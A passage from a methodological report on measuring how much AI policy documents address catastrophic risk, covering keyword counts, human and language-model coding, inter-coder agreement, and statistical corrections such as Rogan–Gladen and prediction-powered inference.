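The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has some of the most widely available keyword counts in AI policy. *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) uses two sets of legislative records. For the first, Bloomberg Government searched US congressional documents for about a dozen AI terms. For the 2019–2020 Congress, it found them in 173 pieces of legislation, 70 committee reports and 243 Congressional Research Service reports, which together were more than three times the total for the previous Congress.

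The consultancy McKinsey searched American, British and Canadian legislative proceedings for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". In the American record it counted an event once, however many members used the terms, but in the other two it counted each remark. A debate in which ten members each used one of the terms once would therefore add 1 to the American figure and 10 to the British one. McKinsey did not search for the abbreviation "AI", so it missed speakers who used only the short form. Including the abbreviation can produce false matches, however, because in a debate on farming it can stand for artificial insemination or avian influenza.

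By the time of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the search covered 73 countries. The number of legislative sessions that mentioned "artificial intelligence" rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times the number in 2016. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no section on mentions. It measures congressional attention by the number of witnesses at hearings on AI, which rose from 5 in 2017 to 131 in 2023 and was 102 in 2025.

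None of these figures measures how much attention catastrophic risk received, because the searches were for AI in general, not for any particular danger. At most, they provide the denominator for calculating its share. If 50 sessions had discussed catastrophic risk in both 2023 and 2024, its share would have fallen from 3.2% to 2.6% while the AI Index reported a 21% rise in mentions of AI. The witness count has the same limitation. Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses into 12 subject areas, the largest being general AI governance and national security, but catastrophic risk is not one of them.

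Even as a denominator, a keyword count can include texts that have little to do with AI. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition lists a French law on access to cultural works, which mentions AI as a tool a regulator may use to detect piracy, and a Massachusetts law that spends $1.26 billion on information technology, of which $25 million is for AI. Spending totals are especially prone to this problem because a keyword match counts a programme's whole budget, including the cost of the drones in a drone programme. The 2021 edition reports that the Pentagon requested more than $5 billion for research programmes whose descriptions contained AI keywords, but only $841 million for AI by the department's own accounting.

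Changes in method can affect a count more than changes in the world. The 2025 edition counted 27 AI-related laws passed in the United States between 2016 and 2024. The 2026 edition, which uses a different dataset, counted 25 between 2016 and 2025. A running total can't fall unless the counting changes, so if the two series were joined, the drop would reflect the change in method.

### Making a keyword count more reliable

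People recognise relevant words much better than they recall them, so King and colleagues propose improving bad keyword lists by having a program suggest words for the researcher to choose from. The researcher starts with a small reference set of documents that are certainly on the subject and a larger set to search. For catastrophic risk, the reference set might include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The program learns to tell the two sets apart, then classifies every document in the larger set. It misclassifies some of them as reference documents, and these are probably about the same subject because they resemble the reference set. The program ranks the words that best distinguish these documents from the rest of the larger set, and the researcher picks the good ones. The researcher can then repeat the process with the longer list.

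King and colleagues tested a simple version of their program on Twitter posts about the Boston bombing, after removing the words that had defined the sets. Without human help, the program suggested "prayforboston", "fbi" and "victim" for the bombing, and words like "celtic" and "sox", from the city's sports teams, for unrelated posts. They acknowledge that this was an easy case, because the unrelated posts dated from before the attack. Documents on catastrophic risk share much of their vocabulary with other writing on AI safety, so the program would probably separate them less cleanly.

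A context window removes some of the false hits by counting "catastrophic" only if an AI term appears within, say, five words on either side. The Helsinki team used that distance when it studied which words occur near "AI". A five-word window would exclude the speech about flooding, but it would also miss "These systems are improving quickly. In ten years they could cause a catastrophic pandemic" if the nearest mention of AI was a paragraph earlier. Narrow windows therefore tend to raise precision and lower sensitivity.

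For any keyword list, the researcher should read a random sample of the documents it flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. The flagged sample gives an estimate of precision. Estimating sensitivity also requires the unflagged sample, which takes more work because relevant documents are so rare in it. In the invented example, the narrow list leaves 976 documents unflagged, 20 of them relevant. A researcher who reads 100 of the 976 will find two relevant documents on average, but about one time in nine will find none and might conclude that the list misses nothing. With good estimates of both precision and sensitivity, the researcher can estimate the true share from the keyword share.

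Researchers can also read a random sample of the whole corpus instead of using keywords. *The Effect of Document Selection on Query-focused Text Analysis* (2026) describes text-analysis systems that use random samples of 200 to 1,000 documents. If 4% of the documents are relevant, a sample of 200 will contain about 8 relevant ones, enough to estimate the share roughly but not to learn much about what those documents propose.

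The broad list is more useful here, even though it gives a poor estimate of the share. It reduces the 1,000 documents to 300 and keeps 38 of the 40 relevant ones. Someone who read those 300 and classified them correctly would estimate the share at 3.8%.

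## Classification by human coders and by language models

After a search has narrowed a corpus to a manageable size, researchers still have to determine which texts belong to the category. Until a few years ago, they usually had students do this using written rules. Many now give the rules to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### How people code texts

Researchers call the written rules for classifying texts a codebook. A codebook for catastrophic risk would define the category, set a minimum severity and use examples to settle boundary cases such as autonomous weapons. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on coding political events, points out that writing such rules takes expertise and several rounds of revision.

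The coders then practise on a batch of texts and compare their answers with the researcher's. The researcher rewrites any rule that people read in different ways. If 3% of the corpus is about catastrophic risk, a random batch of 100 texts will contain only about three examples, so the researcher should add more texts on that subject.

The next step is double coding, in which two people label the same texts independently. The researcher measures their agreement before they discuss anything, because agreement reached in discussion doesn't show that a new coder using the codebook would choose the same labels. In the last step, adjudication, the coders talk through their disagreements or a third person decides. With a large corpus, researchers often double-code only a sample and divide the rest among the coders. Most texts then have only one coder, and agreement on the sample is the main evidence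 that their labels are reliable.

### Agreement on a rare category

Suppose two coders read 1,000 texts. Each flags 30 of them as catastrophic risk, and 15 texts are on both lists.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 15 | 15 |
| First coder: no | 15 | 955 |

The coders gave the same label to 970 texts, so they agree on 97%. But they would have agreed on most texts even if each had picked 30 at random, because nearly every label is a "no". The chance that both say yes is 0.03 × 0.03 and the chance that both say no is 0.97 × 0.97, which together make 94.2%. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with this chance agreement, $p_e$:

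$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.97 - 0.9418}{1 - 0.9418} \approx 0.48$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A common rule of thumb is that kappa should be at least 0.8 and that results below about 0.67 are too unreliable to use. If the category had covered half the texts, 97% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.94.

Raw agreement can be high even if one coder does no work. A second coder who flagged nothing would also agree with the first on 97% of the texts, but kappa would be 0.

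Both coders in the example report a share of 3%, but each flagged only half of the texts that the other flagged. After adjudication, the share is 1.5% if only texts flagged by both coders are kept, and 4.5% if all texts flagged by either coder are kept.

Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of coders. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares people and models on texts from 13 political science articles, uses it to check the human coders. The formula is

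$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is also about 0.48 in the example. It can cope with texts that some coders skipped, and on an ordered scale it can treat a 1 against a 3 as a worse disagreement than a 2 against a 3.

Some statisticians think kappa and alpha understate agreement on rare categories, and prefer a measure such as Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 is 0.97 for the two coders, but it would also be 0.97 if the second coder flagged nothing, so it's a poor guide to whether people can find the few texts that matter here.

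### The MIT pipeline

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the AI Risk Repository, has used a language model to classify the documents in AGORA. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues published the pilot in October 2025 as *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. According to CSET, whose researchers took part, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents. The total had passed 1,000 by April 2026, when CSET announced an update.

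The model scores every document on each of the repository's 24 risks, giving about 24,000 scores for 1,000 documents. It uses a scale from 1 (absent) to 3 (good coverage), where the pilot used five points. Hung and colleagues adopted the three-point scale for their measures of breadth and depth. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, learnbydoingwithsteven's newsletter summary of the update, describes this scale as more reliable and adds that the team changed the prompts (the written instructions to the model) to make its scoring less overconfident.

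A shorter scale can raise agreement even if nobody reads more carefully. Two reviewers who gave a document a 4 and a 5 on the old scale might both give it a 3 on the new one. This loss of detail is reasonable for anyone who only wants to know whether a document mentions a risk and whether it goes beyond a mention.

The present rubric still leaves some texts without a clear score. A document that spent ten pages on AI-designed pathogens but proposed no measures would be too long for a 2 and would not qualify for a 3, which requires measures. Hung and colleagues also describe a looser threshold for a 3 in their text than in the rubric. The looser version requires clear and specific references and several sentences of description, so the same document would earn a 3.

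The model doesn't always follow the rule that a document must address the risk itself. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the model tends to find coverage where a document merely contains language about governance. The clearest case is "governance failure", the risk that rules and oversight can't keep up with AI. A bill that sets up an oversight board uses many of the words in the definition of this risk, even if it never discusses how oversight might fail. The Initiative wrote in notes to its *AI Governance Map* that the model's understanding of governance failure was not correct enough to support the finding that documents often cover it.

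Hung and colleagues nevertheless list governance failure among the most widely mentioned risks, found in 267 of their 684 federal documents. The revised prompts may have fixed part of the problem, but it would be safer to leave this category out of any ranking.

None of the three definitions of catastrophic risk includes governance failure, so the error doesn't directly affect counts based on them. A similar error might, because a bill that asks an agency to write testing standards for "advanced AI" without naming a harm resembles a bill about dangerous capabilities in much the same way.

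### What six documents can establish

Six documents are enough to show whether a model can follow the instructions and whether one model is much worse than the others. Six reviewers are more than enough, since their answers show how much people disagree.

The test uses only six documents, and each provides one answer per risk, so it is too small to establish how accurate the model is on a particular risk. Only 38 of Hung and colleagues' 684 federal documents mention AI that pursues its own goals, the subdomain closest to loss of control. If the six documents had been drawn at random from those 684, there would have been a 71% chance that none mentioned it. In that case, the test could not have shown whether the model recognises a document that does.

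False hits would also be hard to notice. A model that wrongly flags 5% of irrelevant documents would flag none in a sample of six such documents about three times in four. Across the federal documents, the same model would produce more than 30 false hits, almost as many as the 38 mentions in the published count.

Picking the best of five models on six documents also tends to overstate the winner's performance, since some of its lead may be luck with those documents. And the pilot predates the current scale and prompts, so its results apply to a somewhat different instrument.

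The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the patterns it found indicative and says a systematic validation study is under way. In the meantime, it uses spot-checks to find misclassifications and improve the tool. Spot-checks give an error rate only if the checkers draw documents at random and record correct classifications as well as wrong ones.

For rare risks, part of the validation would be quick. In a few days, one person could read all 38 documents flagged for AI pursuing its own goals and count how many belong there. Finding the documents that the model missed would take longer, because they would be among the other 646. AGORA's own tags could help with that search, because they are human labels for the same documents, produced by analysts and annotators according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the dataset. The tags don't match the model's categories exactly, but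 a document that people tagged for safety and the model scored 1 on every safety risk would be a good one to reread.

### How well models do on similar tasks

Language models agreed well with human coders in two tests with the MIT taxonomy. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), researchers and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each sorted 300 harms from news stories into the repository's seven broad domains. GPT-4o's average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.90 out of 1. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a model to classify the repository's own entries and found that it matched the manual coding 83% of the time.

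In some of the mismatches, both classifications were defensible. One entry concerned anonymous people who accumulate resources online, such as the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. The model put it under malicious actors, while the repository has it under AI safety, failures and limitations. The difference could still affect a count, because the narrow definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control but not misuse by people.

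Both tests were also easier than measuring attention. Every item already described a risk or harm from AI, so the model only had to choose which kind. A model classifying bills must first determine whether the text mentions any such risk or harm, and the MIT pipeline tends to make errors at this step.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, come closer to that task. They collected 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, searched them for keywords, and used a language model to code each matching passage for the same 24 risks.

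People reviewed all 4,800 of the model's classifications, each of which covered one company and one risk. The same review for AGORA would involve about five times as many decisions and longer documents.

Even when a model classifies reliably, the measured share depends on how explicit a passage must be to count. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a model to grade the risk passages in companies' annual reports by how explicit they were. In 2025, 41.2% of reports had at least one passage with a risk label, but only 30.3% had an explicit one. An author could quote either figure as the share of reports that mention AI risk.

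### LLM hacking

A researcher who uses a language model to classify texts has to choose the model, the wording of the prompt and several technical settings, and often many combinations are reasonable. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied how these choices can change a study's conclusion, a problem they named LLM hacking. The name comes from "p-hacking", the practice of trying different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result.

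If $\theta^*$ is the true result, $\Phi$ the set of reasonable configurations and $\hat\theta(\phi)$ the result from configuration $\phi$, the risk is the probability of a wrong conclusion from a configuration drawn at random:

$$\text{risk} = P_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left(\hat\theta(\phi) \neq \theta^*\right)$$

Baumann and colleagues measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions by repeating 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The conclusions were wrong in about 31% of cases for the most capable models and in half for the small ones. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting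 humour to more than 65% for some configurations on classifying ideology and framing. Deciding whether a bill treats AI as a catastrophic risk is probably more like classifying ideology or framing than detecting humour.

Someone who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it by choosing the model and prompt. At least one combination produced a significant effect in 94.4% of cases where there was no true effect, and at least one reversed the direction of the effect in 68.3% of cases where there was one.

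The choice of prompt could change the trend in an attention share. If a model classifies 500 AI bills from each of two years, one prompt might lead it to flag 20 in the first year and 30 in the second, so the measured share devoted to catastrophic risk rises by half. An equally sensible prompt might lead it to flag 28 and 27, which is almost no change. An advocate and a critic could each publish one of these results and describe the method honestly without mentioning the other prompt.

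The 31% doesn't carry over directly to such counts, because Baumann and colleagues tested whether a difference was statistically significant. Many of the errors occurred close to the significance cut-off, where the error rate approached 70%. If 2% of bills address loss of control, a count with many misclassified bills could still be enough to establish that the share is below 10%, but it might not be enough to establish a rise from 2% to 3%. Newer models than those tested may do better, but higher accuracy is only a partial remedy, because a model's performance on a task accounted for just 8% of the explained variation in risk.

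Careful prompt writing helped even less, at under 1%. This is compatible with *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), which reports significant variation between prompts that mean the same thing. Changing the prompt changes the labels, but no style of prompt reliably leads to correct conclusions.

That paper recommends collecting several ratings of each text and keeping the most common label, known as a majority rating. This removes much of the random variation, but not errors that the model makes under every prompt. For example, the model might consistently mistake talk of oversight for governance failure.

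Researchers can at least test how much their choices affect the results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends classifying the same texts with several models, with several prompts, and repeatedly with one model and one prompt, then calculating agreement as for human coders. Researchers measuring an attention share could easily report the lowest and highest figures they obtained. Publicly choosing the configuration before seeing any results, as Baumann and colleagues advise, would also make it harder to select a convenient one.

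None of this replaces human labels. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using 100 human labels alone produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors. Yet of the 85 papers they reviewed that recommend language models for annotation, 48 didn't address validation. Validation is needed even when human coders agree closely, because their agreement did not correlate with the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from the model's labels.

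### Choosing between people and models

Models are much cheaper than human coders. If a document takes half an hour to read properly, two coders need a total of 1,000 hours to each read 1,000 documents, which is about half a year of full-time work for one person. Models become expensive only for very large collections. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) puts the price of labelling several million items with the most advanced models at five to six figures. A team that later adds a severity test to its codebook can also rerun a model overnight at little cost, whereas human coders would have to reread everything.

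Some of the savings can pay for people to read the texts the model is unsure about. The more closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy, the better this works. In the same paper, the best language model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average in the median test. This approach would still miss the model's confident mistakes, so people should also read a random sample of the texts it classified confidently.

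Human coders get tired and drift from the codebook over months, and two coders may drift in different directions. A language model doesn't get tired, but it can repeat the same mistake. Double coding will probably reveal that one student out of four misinterprets "dangerous capabilities", but a single model may misinterpret the term in all 1,000 documents, and rerunning it will give the same wrong answer.

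A model can also read a Chinese regulation in the original, so the result doesn't depend on whether a translator chose "safety" or "security" for *anquan*. A human team would need trained coders for every language. But the MIT pilot doesn't show how well this works, because all six test documents came from US jurisdictions and most of AGORA is American and in English. Researchers should measure agreement separately in each language before comparing countries, since a model that misses more in Chinese than in English would make China look less concerned than it is.

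A human coder can explain a label when a reader challenges it, but may be reconstructing the reasoning months later. A model can quote the passage it based a score on when it assigns the score, and anyone can check the quotation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lets users look up the scores of individual documents, so outsiders can spot at least some errors.

Repeating a whole classification can be hard if it was done with a cloud-based language model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that companies may change these models without telling users. A researcher who runs a downloaded model can keep the exact version, though it may be less accurate.

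The exact prompt should also be public. The appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper swaps the definitions of fraud and of weapons and mass harm. The error is probably only in the table, but if it was also in the model's instructions, the counts for the two risks (160 documents for fraud and 112 for weapons) could be reversed.

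## Correcting a share for classification errors

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still badly misestimate the share of a rare category. Suppose 300 texts in a corpus of 10,000, or 3%, are truly about catastrophic risk. A language model flags 90% of the relevant texts (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the irrelevant ones unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 270 relevant texts and 485 of the 9,700 irrelevant ones. The measured share is 755 out of 10,000, or 7.55%, which is about two and a half times the true share.

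With true share $p$, sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, the apparent share $a$ is

$$a = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the apparent share is too high when the true share is below $(1-Sp)/(2-Se-Sp)$ and too low when it is above. For this model, that threshold is 33%, where misses and false hits cancel out.

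When a category is rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. If the model found every relevant text, the apparent share would rise to 7.85%, even further from the true share. If its specificity rose to 99% instead, the apparent share would fall to 3.7%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. If that share is 0.1%, a model that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content will be wrong about roughly half of what it flags. The team therefore writes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable.

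Overall accuracy hides the problem when a category is rare, as does raw agreement between coders. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) argues, for the same reason, that this should be interpreted as precision and recall.

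Constant error rates also distort trends. If the true share doubled from 3% to 6%, the apparent share would rise from 7.55% to 10.1%, an increase of only a third.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen published a solution in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they call the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of prevalence. Multiplying out the formula for the apparent share gives

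$$a = p\,(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

and solving for $p$ gives their correction:

$$p = \frac{a + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the example, the corrected share is (0.0755 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0255 / 0.85 = 3%, which is the true share.

The denominator is the rate at which the model flags relevant texts (90%) minus the rate at which it flags irrelevant ones (5%). If the two rates were equal, the denominator would be zero and the apparent share would contain no information about the true one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the difference is small.

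Even with a good model, the correction is sensitive to the assumed specificity if the category is rare. The table shows the corrected share under different assumptions about specificity, given an apparent share of 7.55%.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 92% | −0.5% |
| 93% | 0.7% |
| 94% | 1.8% |
| 95% | 3.0% |
| 96% | 4.1% |
| 97% | 5.2% |

A mistake about sensitivity does much less damage. Assuming 80% instead of 90% gives 3.4%, and assuming 100% gives 2.7%.

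The negative share in the table indicates that a specificity of 92% is too low. A model with that specificity would flag about 8% of a corpus that contained nothing relevant, which is more than the observed 7.55%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) recommends discarding values that are incompatible with the data in this way.

Corrected shares are sometimes negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film dataset was estimated from only 3 labels, and three of the four corrected shares for that dataset were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero. This avoids reporting an impossible number, but the resulting zero isn't evidence that the category is absent.

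*Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that reweighting cannot recover the true share if the model flags nothing at all. When a model finds no bills on loss of control, the corpus may contain none, or the model may be unable to recognise them.

The same paper warns against measuring sensitivity on one unit of text and using it to correct a share of another. The same problem arises with specificity. Suppose a model has a specificity of 99% on single paragraphs, and a researcher counts a bill as relevant if the model flags any paragraph in it. If the errors are independent, an irrelevant bill of 50 paragraphs has a 61% chance of not being flagged ($0.99^{50}$). Correcting the share of bills with the 99% figure would leave most of the false positives in the estimate.

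### Uncertainty in the error rates

Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a validation sample, a set of texts that experts have also labelled. The estimates are uncertain, and so is any share corrected with them. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n} + \dfrac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m} + \dfrac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{r}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

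where $n$ is the number of texts the model classified, and $m$ and $r$ are the numbers of relevant and irrelevant texts in the validation sample. If $p$ is 3%, the uncertainty about sensitivity has a weight of 0.0009 and the uncertainty about specificity a weight of 0.94.

Their example is a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so a conventional 95% interval would run from below zero to almost 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, which is based on a validation study with only 32 HIV-negative people, one of whom tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%.

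A corrected share can be less precise than an estimate made without the model. Suppose experts read 200 random texts from a large corpus with a true share of 3%. They will find about 6 relevant texts, and their labels alone will estimate the share with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. If the researcher instead uses the 200 labels to estimate the model's error rates and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction, the margin of error is about 3.6 points. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the corrected share is more precise than the experts' labels alone. In this example, the model's specificity would have to be about 98%.

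These margins are approximate because the usual formulas work badly with so few relevant texts. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly, and several common alternatives treat sensitivity and specificity as known. Lee and colleagues improve the interval by adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. Simulation is another option. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* recalculates the corrected share 10,000 times, each time with resampled data and newly drawn values for sensitivity and specificity.

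### Combining machine labels with expert labels

Instead of estimating error rates, researchers can measure the average error directly. In **prediction-powered inference**, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model labels all $N$ texts and experts label a random sample of $n$. The estimated share is the mean of the machine labels plus the mean error in the expert sample:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \hat y_j)$$

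Here $\hat y$ is the model's label and $y$ the expert's, each 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. Suppose a model flags 150 of 2,000 bills, or 7.5%, and experts read a random sample of 200. They find 7 relevant bills. The model flagged 6 of these, missed 1, and wrongly flagged 12 others in the sample. The mean error is (1 − 12) / 200, or −5.5%, so the estimate is 7.5% − 5.5% = 2%.

The experts' own sample gives 3.5%. The estimate is lower because the model flagged 9% of the bills in the sample but only 7.5% of all the bills, which suggests that the sample contains more relevant bills than usual. But most of the bills this model flags are irrelevant, so lowering the estimate by the full 1.5 points is probably too much. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduces a weight, $\lambda$, which for a share gives

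$$\hat p = \text{expert share} + \lambda\,(\text{machine share in corpus} - \text{machine share in sample})$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the basic estimator, and with $\lambda = 0$ it does not use the model. Setting $\lambda = 1/3$ gives 3.5% − 0.5% = 3%. The method calculates $\lambda$ from the data, and *PPI++* reports that the result is essentially never worse than using the expert labels alone.

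The gain can be modest for a rare category. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for a true share of 3%, a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and expert labels for a random sample of 200 items from a much larger corpus.

| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±2.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic | ±3.1 |
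| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±2.0 |

**Design-based supervised learning** is a closely related method from political science. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with

$$\tilde y_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is a prediction of the expert's label, $R_i$ is 1 if an expert read the text and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting that text for an expert. The estimated share is the average of these values. If a text had a 10% chance of selection, its error counts ten times, because it stands for ten texts. The prediction can draw on the machine label and on other information, such as a bill's sponsor. To avoid overfitting, the researchers predict each text's label with a model fitted to other texts. The method needs no assumption about how good the predictions are,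 but the researcher must know the selection probabilities, and none of them can be zero.

Egami and colleagues tested this correction with 100 expert labels on each of 17 datasets. On a misinformation dataset, a language model was right 78% of the time, and its uncorrected share was off by 9 percentage points. The corrected share had almost no bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for expert labels alone. On a toxic language dataset, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the uncorrected share was off by 35 points. The correction removed the bias there too, but the result was hardly more precise than using the expert labels alone.

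They also tested the method on congressional bills that trained coders had sorted by topic. In one version, 1,000 of 10,000 bills were about the economy, and GPT-3 labelled 90% of the bills correctly, no better than a program that never flagged a bill as economic. They then estimated how a bill's topic was related to its sponsor's party, chamber and ideology. The results were reliable only when they used the expert labels alone or the design-based method. A study of which party writes the bills on catastrophic risk would face the same problem, because a model may make more mistakes on one party's bills than on the other's.

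These methods work best when the expert sample comes from the corpus being measured. Suppose experts check bills from 2025, when the true share is 3%, and a researcher uses that sample to correct the model's estimate for 2026, when the true share is 6%. Subtracting the average error found in the 2025 sample gives 5.55%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 6%, as long as the model's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But if new vocabulary reduced specificity from 95% to 93%, the correction would give 8.2%. Drawing a new expert sample for each year or country is safer.

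### Sampling for a rare category

Experts would have to read about 3,100 randomly chosen texts to estimate a share of 3% to within a fifth of its value. They can usually read fewer if they sort the texts into groups, or strata, by machine score and read more of the likely positives. Suppose they read 500 texts from a corpus of 10,000, and the model flags every text in the high-score group.

| Machine score | Texts in corpus | Texts read | Relevant texts found | Estimated relevant texts in corpus |
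|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 200 | 68 | 272 |
| Middle | 1,200 | 150 | 3 | 24 |
| Low | 8,000 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated share is 296 out of 10,000 texts, or 3%. Of the 500 texts the experts read, 71 (14%) were relevant, whereas a random sample of 500 would contain about 15. The experts deliberately read more of the texts likely to be relevant, so the researcher has to weight each group of texts by its share of the corpus.

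Sensitivity and specificity need the same reweighting. Specificity is about 95% with reweighting but appears to be 69% without it, because the sample overrepresents the model's false positives. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues estimate their model's error rates from samples drawn with known probabilities.

The experts should also read some texts with low scores. Each one they read represents 53 others, so finding one relevant text among them would have raised the estimate from 3% to 3.5%. Although they found none in the 150 they read, as many as 2% of the low-score texts could plausibly be relevant, which would add 1.6 percentage points to the share.

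Pinterest's system uses a continuous version of the same idea. It is more likely to select content with a higher risk score or more views, and it adds a small constant to the score so that content with a very low score can still be selected. The score affects only the chance of selection, and a separate language model assigns the label.

Baumann and colleagues tested a strategy that gives experts only the texts on which a model is least confident. The other texts have no chance of being selected, so no reweighting can represent them. Another strategy they tested favours texts where the model is likely to be wrong but mixes in 10% uniform sampling, so every text has some chance of being selected.

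### What a published share should report

Edwards and colleagues think the largest barrier to using the Rogan–Gladen correction may be a lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity. Researchers who publish an attention share can easily provide this information. They should report the number of texts in the corpus and the number flagged, separately for every year, country or party they compare. For the validation sample, they should report the number of true hits, false hits, misses and correct rejections, the unit they counted, and each text's chance of selection. Percentages aren't enough, because a specificity of 97% could come from 31 texts out of 32 or 970 out of 1,000.

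Researchers should say whether the experts saw the model's label before choosing their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed the model's verdict, which may have made people more likely to agree with it. Researchers should also report the corrected share beside the uncorrected one, with an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates.

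If a publication doesn't report error rates, readers can try a range of plausible values. For example, Hung and colleagues count 38 documents, or 5.6% of their corpus, as mentioning AI pursuing its own goals. If sensitivity is 90%, the corrected share is 5.1% with a specificity of 99% and 1.8% with a specificity of 96%.

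## What US federal AI documents address

AGORA's coverage is most complete for the US federal government. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the archive is meant to include every federal AI law and regulation proposed or enacted since 2020, every executive order on AI, and any agency document on AI of major popular or scholarly interest. Its coverage of state and foreign documents is less systematic.

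Hung and colleagues used only the federal documents, which kept their study within one legal system. They found 684 whose most recent major step, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

### What the corpus contains

AGORA is a broad corpus. Arnold and colleagues include texts on machine learning, autonomous machines and algorithmic decisions, even if the texts never use the words "artificial intelligence". One of the 684 documents, a section of a law on flood forecasting, concerns a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and treats AI as a possible research priority. Another is an act on AI training for federal purchasing staff. There is little reason to expect either to discuss loss of control, but both add to the total and so lower the share of documents that address catastrophic risk.

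Hung and colleagues give every document the same weight, so the fellowship counts as much as a major executive order. They list this as a limitation and suggest that future researchers look for a way to weight documents.

AGORA splits the annual defence acts into sections, which probably has a larger effect. Suppose 300 of the 684 documents were sections of six defence acts, and 10 of the remaining documents dealt substantively with loss of control. The share would be 1.5% with the acts split and 2.6% (10 in 390) with each act counted once. The 300 is invented, but defence is certainly a large part of the corpus, since 415 of the documents mention the national security sector and 282 of those cover it in detail.

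AGORA excludes general laws, so it probably misses more of the government's work on misuse than on loss of control. For example, developing a biological weapon is already a federal crime, whether or not AI is involved, but there is no obvious comparable older law against losing control of an AI system. AGORA also lacks classified documents, which could matter most for weapons and cyberattacks.

The published totals for each risk combine proposals with laws in force, so they can't show how much of the coverage took effect. Comparing snapshots of the archive from different years would also be misleading, because the mix of documents has changed. Annotators began with enacted federal laws and regulations, which made up most of the 168 documents they had fully annotated by July 2024. The archive now has over 1,000 documents, many of them proposals.

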